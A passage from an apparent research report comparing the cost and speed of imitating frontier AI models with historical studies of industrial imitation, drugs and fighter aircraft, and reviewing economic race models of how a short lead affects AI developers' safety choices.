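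The AI ratios of about 6% to 14% include only final training runs or only R&D. They are more comparable to the 0.20 in this example than to the 0.68, so comparing them with Mansfield's 0.65 makes AI look cheaper to copy than it is.

### What patents add

Rivals imitated about 60% of the successful patented products in the study within four years of launch. A patent usually made copying somewhat more expensive but rarely made it impossible.

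The companies estimated that patents had raised the imitator's costs by a median of 11%, and that a patent would have added about 6% for products without one. In two cases a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, because the innovator would have had to publish something it was keeping secret.

Drugs were the exception, with a median increase of about 30%, compared with about 10% in chemicals and 7% in electronics and machinery. Mansfield repeats all these figures unchanged in *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*.

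The median doesn't reflect the few patents that had a large effect. Mansfield's 1984 summary gives estimates for 33 products. The patent added less than 20% to the cost of imitation for 23 of them, but at least doubled it for six. About half the patents delayed the first imitator by less than a few months, while about 15% delayed it by four years or more.

### How quickly rivals find out

An imitator first has to learn what the innovator is doing. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield collected data from 100 American companies. On average, rivals learned about a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they knew in detail how a new product or process worked.

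Putting that knowledge to use takes longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* traces the spread of ideas through citations, which show when one company builds on another's work. The most common lag between companies was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

AI developers have been much faster, at least in the best-known case. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1-preview by about four months. By Mansfield's averages, rivals in 1985 took longer than that to learn how a new product worked.

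### Surveys of research managers

In two large surveys, managers described how companies protect their inventions. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, had 650 research executives in 130 industries rate each kind of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, asked 1,478 industrial laboratories in 1994 what percentage of their innovations each method had protected effectively.

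Both surveys separated new products from new processes, the methods a company uses to make things.

| Protection | Products, 1980s survey (1 to 7) | Processes, 1980s survey (1 to 7) | Products, 1994 survey | Processes, 1994 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
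| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.1 | 5.0 | not asked | not asked |
| Manufacturing capabilities | not asked | not asked | 46% | 43% |

Managers rated lead time above patents in all four columns. In the 1980s they rated secrecy above patents for processes but below them for products, since a company can hide a process in its factory but not a product it sells. By 1994 they rated secrecy higher for both. Among the 33 industries that Cohen and colleagues compared across the two surveys, the number where secrecy was one of the top two protections for products rose from zero to 24. The researchers don't know what caused the change, though differences between the two questionnaires could explain part of it.

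These ratings are managers' opinions, and two managers with the same opinion may give different scores. But the low rating for patents agrees with Mansfield's cost estimates, which came from different questions.

A closed AI model is in some ways more like a process than a product, because customers see its answers but not the training method. The process columns, where secrecy does well and patents do worst, are therefore probably the better guide to what protects an AI developer.

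Levin and colleagues also asked what it would cost a rival to duplicate an innovation, as a percentage of the innovator's R&D cost. This is closer to the AI ratios than Mansfield's definition is. The table counts each of 127 industries once, by its median answer:

| Kind of new product | Under 25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% | Over 100% | Timely copy not possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 1 | 4 | 17 | 63 | 30 | 12 |
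| Major, unpatented | 5 | 13 | 58 | 40 | 7 | 4 |
| Typical, unpatented | 9 | 58 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

Z.ai's estimated cost of matching GPT-5.2, at 6%, falls in the first column. Only 5 of the 127 industries fell in that column for a major unpatented product. Even if the true cost were four times the estimate, Z.ai would still have copied more cheaply than is usual for a major innovation.

AI followers are also quick by this standard. Duplicating a major unpatented product took one to three years in 89 of 129 industries, and less than a year in only 25. The comparison is loose because an AI lag counts from the leader's release, and the follower may already have been working on the same idea by then. Without knowing when the follower started, nobody outside the companies can calculate a proper imitation time ratio for an AI model.

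AI seems to have a fairly ordinary number of capable imitators. The typical industry had three to five companies that could duplicate a major innovation. In AI, Moonshot, Alibaba, xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek have all come close to the leaders at various times.

The survey's findings on patents are broadly consistent with Mansfield's. Levin and colleagues calculated that a patent raised the cost of copying a drug by 40 percentage points, a major chemical product by 30 and a major electronics product by 7 to 15.

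They also cite the 1981 study as finding an increase of 20 points in chemicals, but Mansfield's own summaries give about 10%. A difference in units can't explain this, because if imitation costs 65% as much as innovation, a 10% increase in imitation cost is only 6 or 7 points. Perhaps one figure is an average and the other a median, since a few very strong patents would pull an average up. The two accounts agree on drugs and electronics.

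### Drugs, where the product gives away the secret

The expensive part of developing a drug is finding a molecule that works and showing that it is safe. But Mansfield notes that without patents, imitators could frequently work out a new drug's composition and start producing it quickly and at little cost. Inventors also have to publish a drug's formula to patent it.

Drug patents work because they are easy to enforce. A court can establish whether two molecules are identical more easily than it can decide whether two parts of a complicated machine do the same job in the same way. Drug industry executives rated product patents 6.5 out of 7 for preventing duplication, the highest score among the 18 industries with the most survey responses, while computer makers rated them 3.4.

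The drug industry depends on patents far more than other industries do. Companies in Mansfield's study said they would not have introduced about half of their patented products without patent protection, and most of the products in that half were drugs. Outside the drug industry, the share was below a quarter.

When that protection ends, rivals can sell generic versions of the drug. The formula is public, and the original company has already run the trials that established the drug's safety. A generic manufacturer still has to make the drug to a high standard and show regulators that its version is equivalent, but it doesn't have to discover the drug.

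### Fighter aircraft, where the secret isn't enough

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons, by contrast, have become much harder to copy. They say an imitator gains an advantage only if it can build up the necessary laboratories, factories and skills fairly easily, and if it gets the innovator's knowledge before the weapon is obsolete.

Both conditions held for aircraft a century ago. Car makers could start producing aircraft with the machines and skills they already had, and Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. In the 1930s, Germany went from almost no aircraft industry to the forefront of aviation in three years.

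Since then, aircraft have become far more complicated:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Components in a combat aircraft | hundreds (1930s) | 300,000 (2010s) |
| Lines of onboard software | 1,000 (F-4, 1958) | 5.6 million (F-35, 2015) |

More parts mean more ways for parts to interfere with one another, and tolerances have become tiny. In a turbofan engine, a variation of a tenth of a millimetre can affect how the whole system works. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

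Stolen designs don't remove the difficulty of imitation. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them. Japan had better access when it developed its F-2 fighter, having worked with the United States on weapons for decades and started from the American F-16. The F-2 turned out no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much to produce.

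Much of the missing knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it from experience and can't fully write it down. An engineer with thirty years in manufacturing may know that one design will be easier to build than another without being able to say why. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate that the hardest skills in submarine design require a PhD and at least ten years of experience.

Jet engines have these problems and must also be almost perfectly reliable. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), which draws on the same research, points out that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter with a single engine. It lists turbofan engines among the technologies in which China lagged.

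Six in seven of Mansfield's products were cheaper to copy than to invent, so a summary of Gilli and Gilli's article goes too far in claiming, as a general rule, that imitation "no longer saves time or money". Their main modern case, China's attempt to match the American F-22, ends in 2018, so it doesn't cover any progress China has made since. But the survey by Levin and colleagues supports the broader point that imitation can be expensive. Guided missiles were among the few products in it that were very expensive to duplicate despite weak patent protection, probably because of their complexity.

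### AI compared feature by feature

A frontier model shares some features with each of these cases.

| Feature | Generic drug | Fighter aircraft | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the product reveals | The molecule, which is most of what a rival needs | The parts, but not how to make them work together | Its answers, and its weights if the developer publishes them |
| Tacit skill | Little | A great deal | A good deal, but skilled people change employers |
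| Capital | Modest | Very large, and useless for much else | Very large, but companies can rent it |
| Legal protection | Strong until the patent expires | Mostly government secrecy | Weak for the methods, stronger for access to chips |
| Useful life | Decades | Decades | Months at the frontier |

The most unusual feature of AI is that rivals can use the product to help train a copy of it, through distillation. Owning a jet engine doesn't give a rival the skill to make one. But distillation is less effective at transferring broad knowledge and the ability to do long tasks. In those areas an AI model is more like the engine, because rivals can see from its behaviour that something is possible but not how to achieve it.

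Anyone can copy an open-weight model perfectly for the cost of a download, which is less than the cost of copying any drug. But the weights don't include the training data, the lessons from failed experiments or the skill to build the next model, so a company that has only the download will be no closer to the frontier when the leaders release a better model.

Tacit skill gives AI leaders some protection, though apparently less than it gives weapons makers. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) describes how engineers who need unpublished know-how often ask peers at competing companies, who are most likely to have it. AI researchers have similar contacts and also move between leaders and followers, while engineers who build stealth aircraft can't talk so freely.

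Still, followers have to work out a lot for themselves, as Z.ai's heavy spending on experiments suggests. Executives in the 1980s survey likewise rated their own R&D as the most effective way to learn about a rival's new products, slightly ahead of taking the products apart. A company that works out what its competitor did often also learns something useful for its own projects.

An imperfect copy is also more useful in AI than in aviation, because a model that is almost as good as the original can still find plenty of customers, while a fighter engine that is almost as reliable as the original may be useless. A follower in AI can release an imperfect model, see where it fails and improve it a few weeks later. This advantage will be smaller for uses where one mistake can ruin a long task.

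The Soviet propellers are a good parallel for capital, because a follower that knows exactly how a leader trained its model still needs enough chips to do the same. But chips are general-purpose equipment that a company can rent, and even the food-delivery company Meituan has its own models. In this respect, AI today is more like aviation around the First World War, when a car maker could enter the business with what it already had, than like aviation now.

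The law does little to stop a rival from using an AI leader's methods. Nearly every language model uses the Transformer, which Google researchers invented. When Anthropic complained about distillation, it cited its terms of service, which are hard to enforce against a company in another country. Even where patents exist, they may not stop a rival. The executives in the 1980s survey thought the main weakness of patents was that competitors could legally invent around them.

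Unlike a patent, which gives the inventor a right over the invention, export controls on chips make one input scarce for some followers, whether they are copying or doing original work. Other followers, such as xAI and Meta, can buy the chips that DeepSeek can't.

Finally, AI models go out of date quickly. Between June 2025 and early March 2026, eight closed models in a row set a new record on the ECI, one every 38 days on average. A four-year-old language model would be worth almost nothing, whereas a rival that took four years to imitate one of Mansfield's products could still have a good business.

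Together, these features make AI cheap to copy where a skill is narrow, where the leaders or other followers have published the method, and where a slightly worse product is good enough. Copying remains expensive where a follower needs broad ability or its own large-scale reinforcement learning, and is most expensive where the follower wants to keep up with the leaders instead of matching one of their old models.

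### Copying a target that keeps moving

Mansfield's ratio compares the costs of two versions of a finished product. An imitator pays once to develop its version and then sells it for years. For an AI follower, the ratio depends heavily on how old the copied model is, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling.

With a catch-up rate of 10, the compute needed to match a model falls to 56% of the original amount after three months, 32% after six and 10% after a year. A cost ratio for AI therefore means little unless the lag is also reported.

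We can correct for the delay by comparing the follower's cost with what the leader would have paid to build the same model on the later date. If the leader's own cost for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of g each year, and the follower catches up after t years, then

same-date ratio = observed ratio × gᵗ.

For Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, the score-adjusted ratio was 14% and the delay was 173 days. With g = 10, the same-date ratio is

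0.14 × 10^(173/365) ≈ 0.42.

But a rate of 10 comes from watching followers catch up, so it already includes some copying. Mertens and colleagues found a slower field-wide rate of about 3.5, which gives a same-date ratio of about 0.25.

By this measure, Moonshot paid between a quarter and two-fifths of what OpenAI would have paid at the time. That is still low compared with a typical ratio in the older studies, but much less unusual than 14%. The correction doesn't remove the uncertainty about GPT-5's training compute. The products Mansfield studied presumably also became easier to develop over time, so a fair comparison would correct his ratios too, though by less.

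However, AI differs most from the older cases in what followers lose by waiting. A company that copies a drug after ten years still ends up with the same drug, but when a company copies an AI model after a year, the leaders have already replaced that model.

The follower also has to pay again for each new model. Suppose a leader spends $100 million on this year's model and quadruples its spending every year, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's compute spending has grown. A follower that always spends a tenth as much pays $10 million for its first copy, $40 million for its second and $160 million for its third. Its cost ratio never changes, but its third copy costs more than the leader's first model. Even at a low ratio, many followers could eventually be unable to afford the next copy.

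The choice of cases also makes AI look cheaper to imitate. Mansfield's sample included 14 products that nobody had imitated yet. The AI ratios come only from pairs in which the follower succeeded, such as R1 and o1. They leave out companies that tried and failed, as well as the leaders' capabilities that no follower has matched yet. Those capabilities may be the hardest to copy, and including them would raise the average.

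It is also harder to decide when an AI follower has finished copying. A generic drug contains the same molecule as the original, but two AI models with the same overall score can have quite different abilities, as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 probably do. If a follower matches a leader in maths but not in long software projects, its cost ratio reflects only a partial copy, and the rest may well cost more.

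The old findings on lead time probably carry over to AI better than the old cost ratios. They don't depend on imitators copying a fixed product, and they come from managers who already knew that rivals could imitate their firms. Levin and colleagues found almost no connection between how effective lead time was in an industry and how expensive or slow its products were to duplicate, so a head start could be valuable even where copying was quick and cheap.

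## What a short lead does in models of an AI race

A leader that slows down to make its AI systems safer gives followers time to catch up. Whether slowing down is worth the risk depends on how long its lead is, what it would lose by being overtaken, and how its rivals would respond. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this choice. The models give different answers about whether a short lead makes AI development more dangerous, mostly because they make different assumptions about what the developers are racing for.

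### How much safety a lead can pay for

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions cost speed, so a team's score in the race is

score = c − s.

The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster gives every team 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

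Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is higher than the second team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the most safety the leader can afford is

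s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams and an enmity of 0.8, a wide and a narrow lead work out as follows:

| | Wide lead (Δ = 0.6) | Narrow lead (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety, Δ / e | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Chance of disaster | 25% | 75% |
| Follower's payoff from overtaking, s − Δ | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Follower's payoff from staying behind, s(1 − e) | 0.15 | 0.05 |

If the leader with the narrow lead were as careful as the other leader, the follower could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.55. Winning would then be worth about 0.55 to the follower, compared with 0.15 for staying behind.

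The lead Δ is the lead in months divided by the months of delay that full precautions would cause. If full precautions meant a delay of ten months, the narrow lead (Δ = 0.2) would be two months. If better methods cut that delay to four months, the same two-month lead would give Δ = 0.5 and allow a safety level of 0.63 instead of 0.25. Even in this simple model, then, working out how careful a leader can be requires an estimate of the delay from precautions as well as an estimate of the lag.

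### Whether it is dangerous to know the gap

Anyone who publishes a lag estimate tells developers how close their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

The model draws each team's capability at random from the range 0 to μ. A large μ means that differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. For two teams and a large enough μ, the chance of disaster is

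(1 + e)² / 3μ² if each team knows only its own capability, and

e/μ − e²/3μ² if everyone knows everything.

The first expression falls faster as μ grows. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when that capability is low, and it then wins only if its rival's capability is also low, which is rare when the range is wide. When the teams know each other's capabilities, one close rival is enough to make the leader cut corners.

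| Enmity e | Range μ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The third row is an exception, because full knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity is moderate and skimping on safety helps a lot. Having five teams instead of two raises the 23% in the second row to 45%.

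These results assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the same model. In their version, a lead in score only improves the odds of winning:

odds of winning = exp(m × lead in score).

The parameter m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 the winner is random, and at very high values the model reduces to the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

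In the main example, knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous only if m, which measures how decisive a lead is, is above about 6. At that value, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a team with a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. In a less decisive race, publishing capabilities lowers the risk, because close rivals gain little by cutting corners and a follower that learns it is far behind has less reason to compete.

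Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, it had 40. The Sputnik launch also sped up a race, but it did so by publicly showing that the two countries were close.

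A few hand-picked cases aren't enough to test the model, but the missile example shows that a wrong estimate of a rival's position can do more harm than a correct one. This is a reason to publish lag estimates with their margins of error.

### When the follower takes the risks

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a narrower lead never makes the leader more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) found that the danger can fall when a follower catches up.

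The players in this model are two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. At any time, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is most likely to win the race, but also most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

A follower that is far behind usually waits, because its early version has little chance of winning. A closer follower may risk deploying an early version if enmity is high, before it has learned to use it safely. Once it catches up, it can deploy a system that is just as powerful and that it understands better, so it takes less risk. If enmity is moderate, the follower doesn't risk deploying early while it is behind, and the danger rises when it catches up.

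AI followers that are a few months behind and have models good enough to win customers are more like the capable follower than the hopeless one. But rival companies probably have less to fear from each other's success than rival states do, so they may also have less reason to take risks. Governments that see AI as a contest for military power could change that.

A leader might also offer a follower something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the size of the gap determines whether such a pact can prevent a race.

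### A market in place of a finish line

AI companies earn money while they compete, so a lead has value even if nobody wins outright. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's. Each firm can speed up or slow down its development at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

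The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means keeping the frontier level with safety knowledge. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the pace of safety knowledge as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The outcome depends on the rate of disaster that a race would bring:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, because each does better by racing.
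- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing can both last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, but racing all the time can't, because a firm would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the rate of disaster is 0.9. The leader has a small lead of 0.1 and must decide whether to slow down while the follower catches up. The table gives the value of each choice relative to the leader's current profits:

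| Leader's choice | What the follower does after catching up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Race | It never catches up | 0.345 |
| Slow down | Slows down too | 0.370 |
| Slow down | Keeps racing | 0.340 |

The leader gains about 7% by slowing down if the follower then does the same, and loses about 1.5% if the follower doesn't. But if the lead were five times as wide, slowing down at once would be worth only 0.337 to the leader even if the follower cooperated, and the leader would rather keep racing.

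This is the opposite of the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a wide lead allows more safety. In a race for a single prize, a leader can use any part of its lead that it doesn't need to win for safety. In a continuing market, the lead itself earns profits, so a leader that is further ahead gives up more by waiting for its rival.

Another difference is that knowing a rival's true position makes restraint easier here, because each firm can see that the other is keeping to an agreement to go slowly. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide new models for a fixed time before release. A firm that breaks the agreement can then build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, firms keep to the agreement only if this hidden period is short.

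For AI, this matters more than the danger Armstrong and colleagues identified. Rivals can already test each other's released models, so they probably learn little from a published lag. They can't see each other's internal models, and secrecy about those could undermine an agreement.

### How much a head start decides

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories, each with a continuing business and a chance to win a prize for commercial leadership. They compete during a takeoff period, which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A catastrophe in any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

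The results depend heavily on how much a head start is worth:

| A one-year head start multiplies the odds by | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| 1.6 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 2.5 (main case) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

If all three followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

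These percentages aren't forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and then chose the value of a head start so that the laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research. The direction of the effect is more informative than the numbers. Each laboratory gains less by rushing when a head start has less influence on the outcome.

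The laboratories in this model start level, so it doesn't directly show what an existing lead does, but its formula for the odds gives some idea. Against two rivals that are level with each other, a laboratory would win the prize a third of the time with no lead, 44% of the time with a six-month lead, and 55% of the time with a one-year lead.

### Cheap copying and the incentive to innovate

Copying shortens leads, so it also affects how much developers invest in getting ahead. The usual argument is that it reduces investment, because a company won't pay for research if rivals can copy the result cheaply. Copying could also increase investment, because a company with a comfortable lead may have little reason to extend it until copying shrinks it.

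Suppose a leader earns $100 million a year from its product. A better product would earn $110 million, but it would cost $15 million to develop and go out of date after a year. The extra $10 million doesn't cover the cost, so the leader doesn't develop it. Then a rival copies the current product, and competition cuts the leader's profit to $30 million a year. The better product would now raise that to $80 million. If the rival needs six months to copy the better product, the leader gains $25 million before then, which more than covers the cost. If the rival needs only one month, the leader gains about $4 million, and the investment no longer pays.

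*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) builds this reasoning into a model of a whole economy with two firms in each industry. In the model, a little imitation almost always speeds up growth, because more firms end up level with a rival and try to pull ahead. The exceptions are markets where competition is already close to its maximum. As imitation becomes extremely easy, growth falls to zero.

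The best-known evidence is about competition in general, not copying. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. Innovation rose with competition up to roughly the level of the median industry, then fell as competition increased further. Their explanation is that competition spurs firms that are level with their rivals but discourages followers, who can expect less profit from catching up.

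Boldrin, Correa Allamand and colleagues (2011), in a paper also called *Competition and Innovation*, reexamined the same data and found no such peak; innovation kept rising as competition increased. They also object to measuring innovation by patents, since many innovations are never patented and companies obtain many patents for legal reasons.

*The Effect of Technological Imitation on Corporate Innovation* (Im and Shon, 2018) used American patents from 1977 to 2005 to measure imitation by how often competitors quickly cited a company's new patents. More imitation went with more innovation until an industry reached the 89th percentile of imitation, and with less innovation beyond that. For the market value of innovation, the turning point was between the 82nd and 85th percentiles.

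This evidence suggests that copying reduces innovation only where it is unusually easy. But a quick citation shows only that a rival built on an idea, not whether it made a cheap substitute for the product. AI followers do both, so AI could be past the turning point on one measure but not the other.

According to Boldrin and colleagues, the pessimistic argument should hold when innovation has large fixed costs, imitation is cheap, and imitators can expand production quickly enough to drive prices down to running costs. Frontier AI meets the first condition and comes close to meeting the second, since imitation costs roughly a tenth of what the leader spends. It fits the third less well, because a follower with a good copy still needs chips to serve customers, and many followers are short of them. This shortage protects leaders less when the copy is an open-weight model, because companies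 with plenty of chips can serve it without having trained it.

### What copying does to safety spending

None of these studies of competition and imitation measured spending on safety, so the effect of copying on safety has to be worked out from theory. In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, s = Δ / e, copying reduces the lead, Δ, which leaves less room for safety, but it also reduces e, because losing is less bad if the loser can soon copy the winner. If copying halves Δ from 0.4 to 0.2 and e from 0.8 to 0.4, the leader's safety stays at 0.5. Cheap copying makes the leader in this model less careful only if it reduces Δ by a larger proportion than e.

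The urge to escape close rivals mostly leads companies to spend more on capability. With a fixed budget for compute and staff, that leaves less for safety, unless customers pay more for safer models. The lower reward for leading instead slows capability research, but a company with smaller profits may also cut its safety budget.

Rivals can copy the findings of safety research, but not the time that a developer spends testing its own model. Free copying normally makes a company less willing to pay for research, but it can make the company more willing when the risk is shared. Suppose a safety method costs $20 million to develop and reduces the leader's expected losses from accidents with its own models by $15 million. That alone doesn't justify developing it, but the method becomes worthwhile if a follower also adopts it and this saves the leader another $10 million by preventing accidents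 that would have hurt the whole industry. The leader would then gain by giving the method away, though it would gain even more if someone else paid for it.

Followers' precautions also affect the risk of disaster, since their models are in use too. Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled this by making the risk depend on the loser's safety as well as the winner's. When enmity is 0.9 and nobody knows anyone's capability, each side in the model chooses 45% less safety if both sides' safety counts equally than if only the winner's counts, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions.

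Developers may use safety findings to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept their speed, but they speed up, so the chance falls only to 66%. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, improved safety raises the total danger. Both states initially refrain from using the most powerful version of a technology if it has a 21% chance of causing a disaster, but they deploy it at once if the chance is 16%.

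Fudenberg and Koh reach the more hopeful result that faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that advance only as fast as safety knowledge can then move almost as fast as firms that race. Sharing safety findings therefore seems most useful when developers have also agreed on a pace.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

Today's AI market looks more like a continuing contest than a race for a single prize. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the highest ECI score among closed models switched between OpenAI and Google four times. No lead in that period ended the contest, which suggests that decisiveness is low for now.

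It could rise, though. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also makes the value of a lead depend on technological uncertainty, and as that uncertainty disappears, even the smallest advantage guarantees a win. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe such a change in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had fallen sharply, and American funding soared. If AI systems take over most AI research, a lead of a few months could become decisive in the same way.

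Most race models also assume that safety slows a developer down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states that if alignment work slows the growth of capability, rivals cut it to the lowest level they can tolerate. Some safety work probably doesn't slow developers down. A model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell, so developers would pay for that work even in a race. But long tests before release do delay a developer, so a short lead puts them at risk.

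Racing can also make safety research less productive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the AI systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. A leader that slows down therefore gets more help from its current models in making the next ones safe.

Finally, the simplest models treat each developer's capability as independent of its rivals', whereas real followers learn from the leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes this learning by having the follower close a share of its gap to the leader, in addition to doing its own research. Suppose a leader gains one point a month, and a follower with no research of its own closes a sixth of the gap each month. The gap settles at 6 points. If the leader pauses for three months, the gap shrinks to about 3.5 points, but it returns almost to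 6 within a year after the leader resumes. A follower that instead advances one point a month through its own research alone would gain 3 points on the leader during the pause and keep them afterward.

Real followers are somewhere between these two. The more a follower depends on the leader, the less of its lead the leader loses by pausing, and the less the leader needs to fear that a follower, careful or reckless, will overtake it. That protection would disappear if another leader kept going, because the follower could learn from that one instead.

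## Using a lag estimate to plan delays, releases and safety work

A lag estimate can inform three decisions: how long a leader can slow down, how soon defenders must be ready for a new ability, and whether a government should try to make the lag longer. Most published estimates are backward lags, which don't quite fit any of these decisions.

| Decision | What to estimate |
|---|---|
| How long a leader can slow down | The nearest rival's forward lag, using internal dates for both sides |
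| How long defenders have | The forward lag for the dangerous ability alone, up to the day anyone can download a model that has it |
| Whether to lengthen the lag | The lag with and without the policy, on one scale and by one matching rule |

### Anthropic's six-week delay

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" and says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

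Six weeks is 1.4 months. If Anthropic stood completely still for that long while everyone else kept up the frontier's usual pace, each of its leads would shrink by 1.4 months:

| Rival | Anthropic's lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|
| An American company level with Anthropic | none | 1.4 months behind |
| An American company three months behind | 3 months | 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, by its lag at release on the Progress Index | 2.1 months | 0.7 months |
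| Open-weight models in early 2026, general capability | 6 to 7 months | 4.6 to 5.6 months |
| Chinese models, by Amodei's range | 6 to 12 months | 4.6 to 10.6 months |

The nearest rival limits how long a delay can be, and the first row is realistic. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's cyber index in October. At the earlier average of one new ECI record every 38 days, a rival could well set one within six weeks. By this calculation, Anthropic risked losing first place to another American company, but probably not to an open-weight developer.

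The calculation overstates the effect of the delay, because Anthropic delayed one stage of training and continued its research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its simulation of how AI systems speed up AI research to compare when dangerous capabilities would arrive with and without the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a median difference of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low.

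Releasing the next flagship six weeks late could delay dangerous capabilities by only days. Researchers can presumably use the six weeks to improve their training methods, so the run starts later but produces a better model. The frontier advances 14 ECI points a year, so six weeks without progress would set it back 1.6 points, and a three-day delay about 0.1.

The estimate covers only the pre-training delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment. That could slow its research more than the delay does. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one generation and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway, and outsiders can't rule that out.

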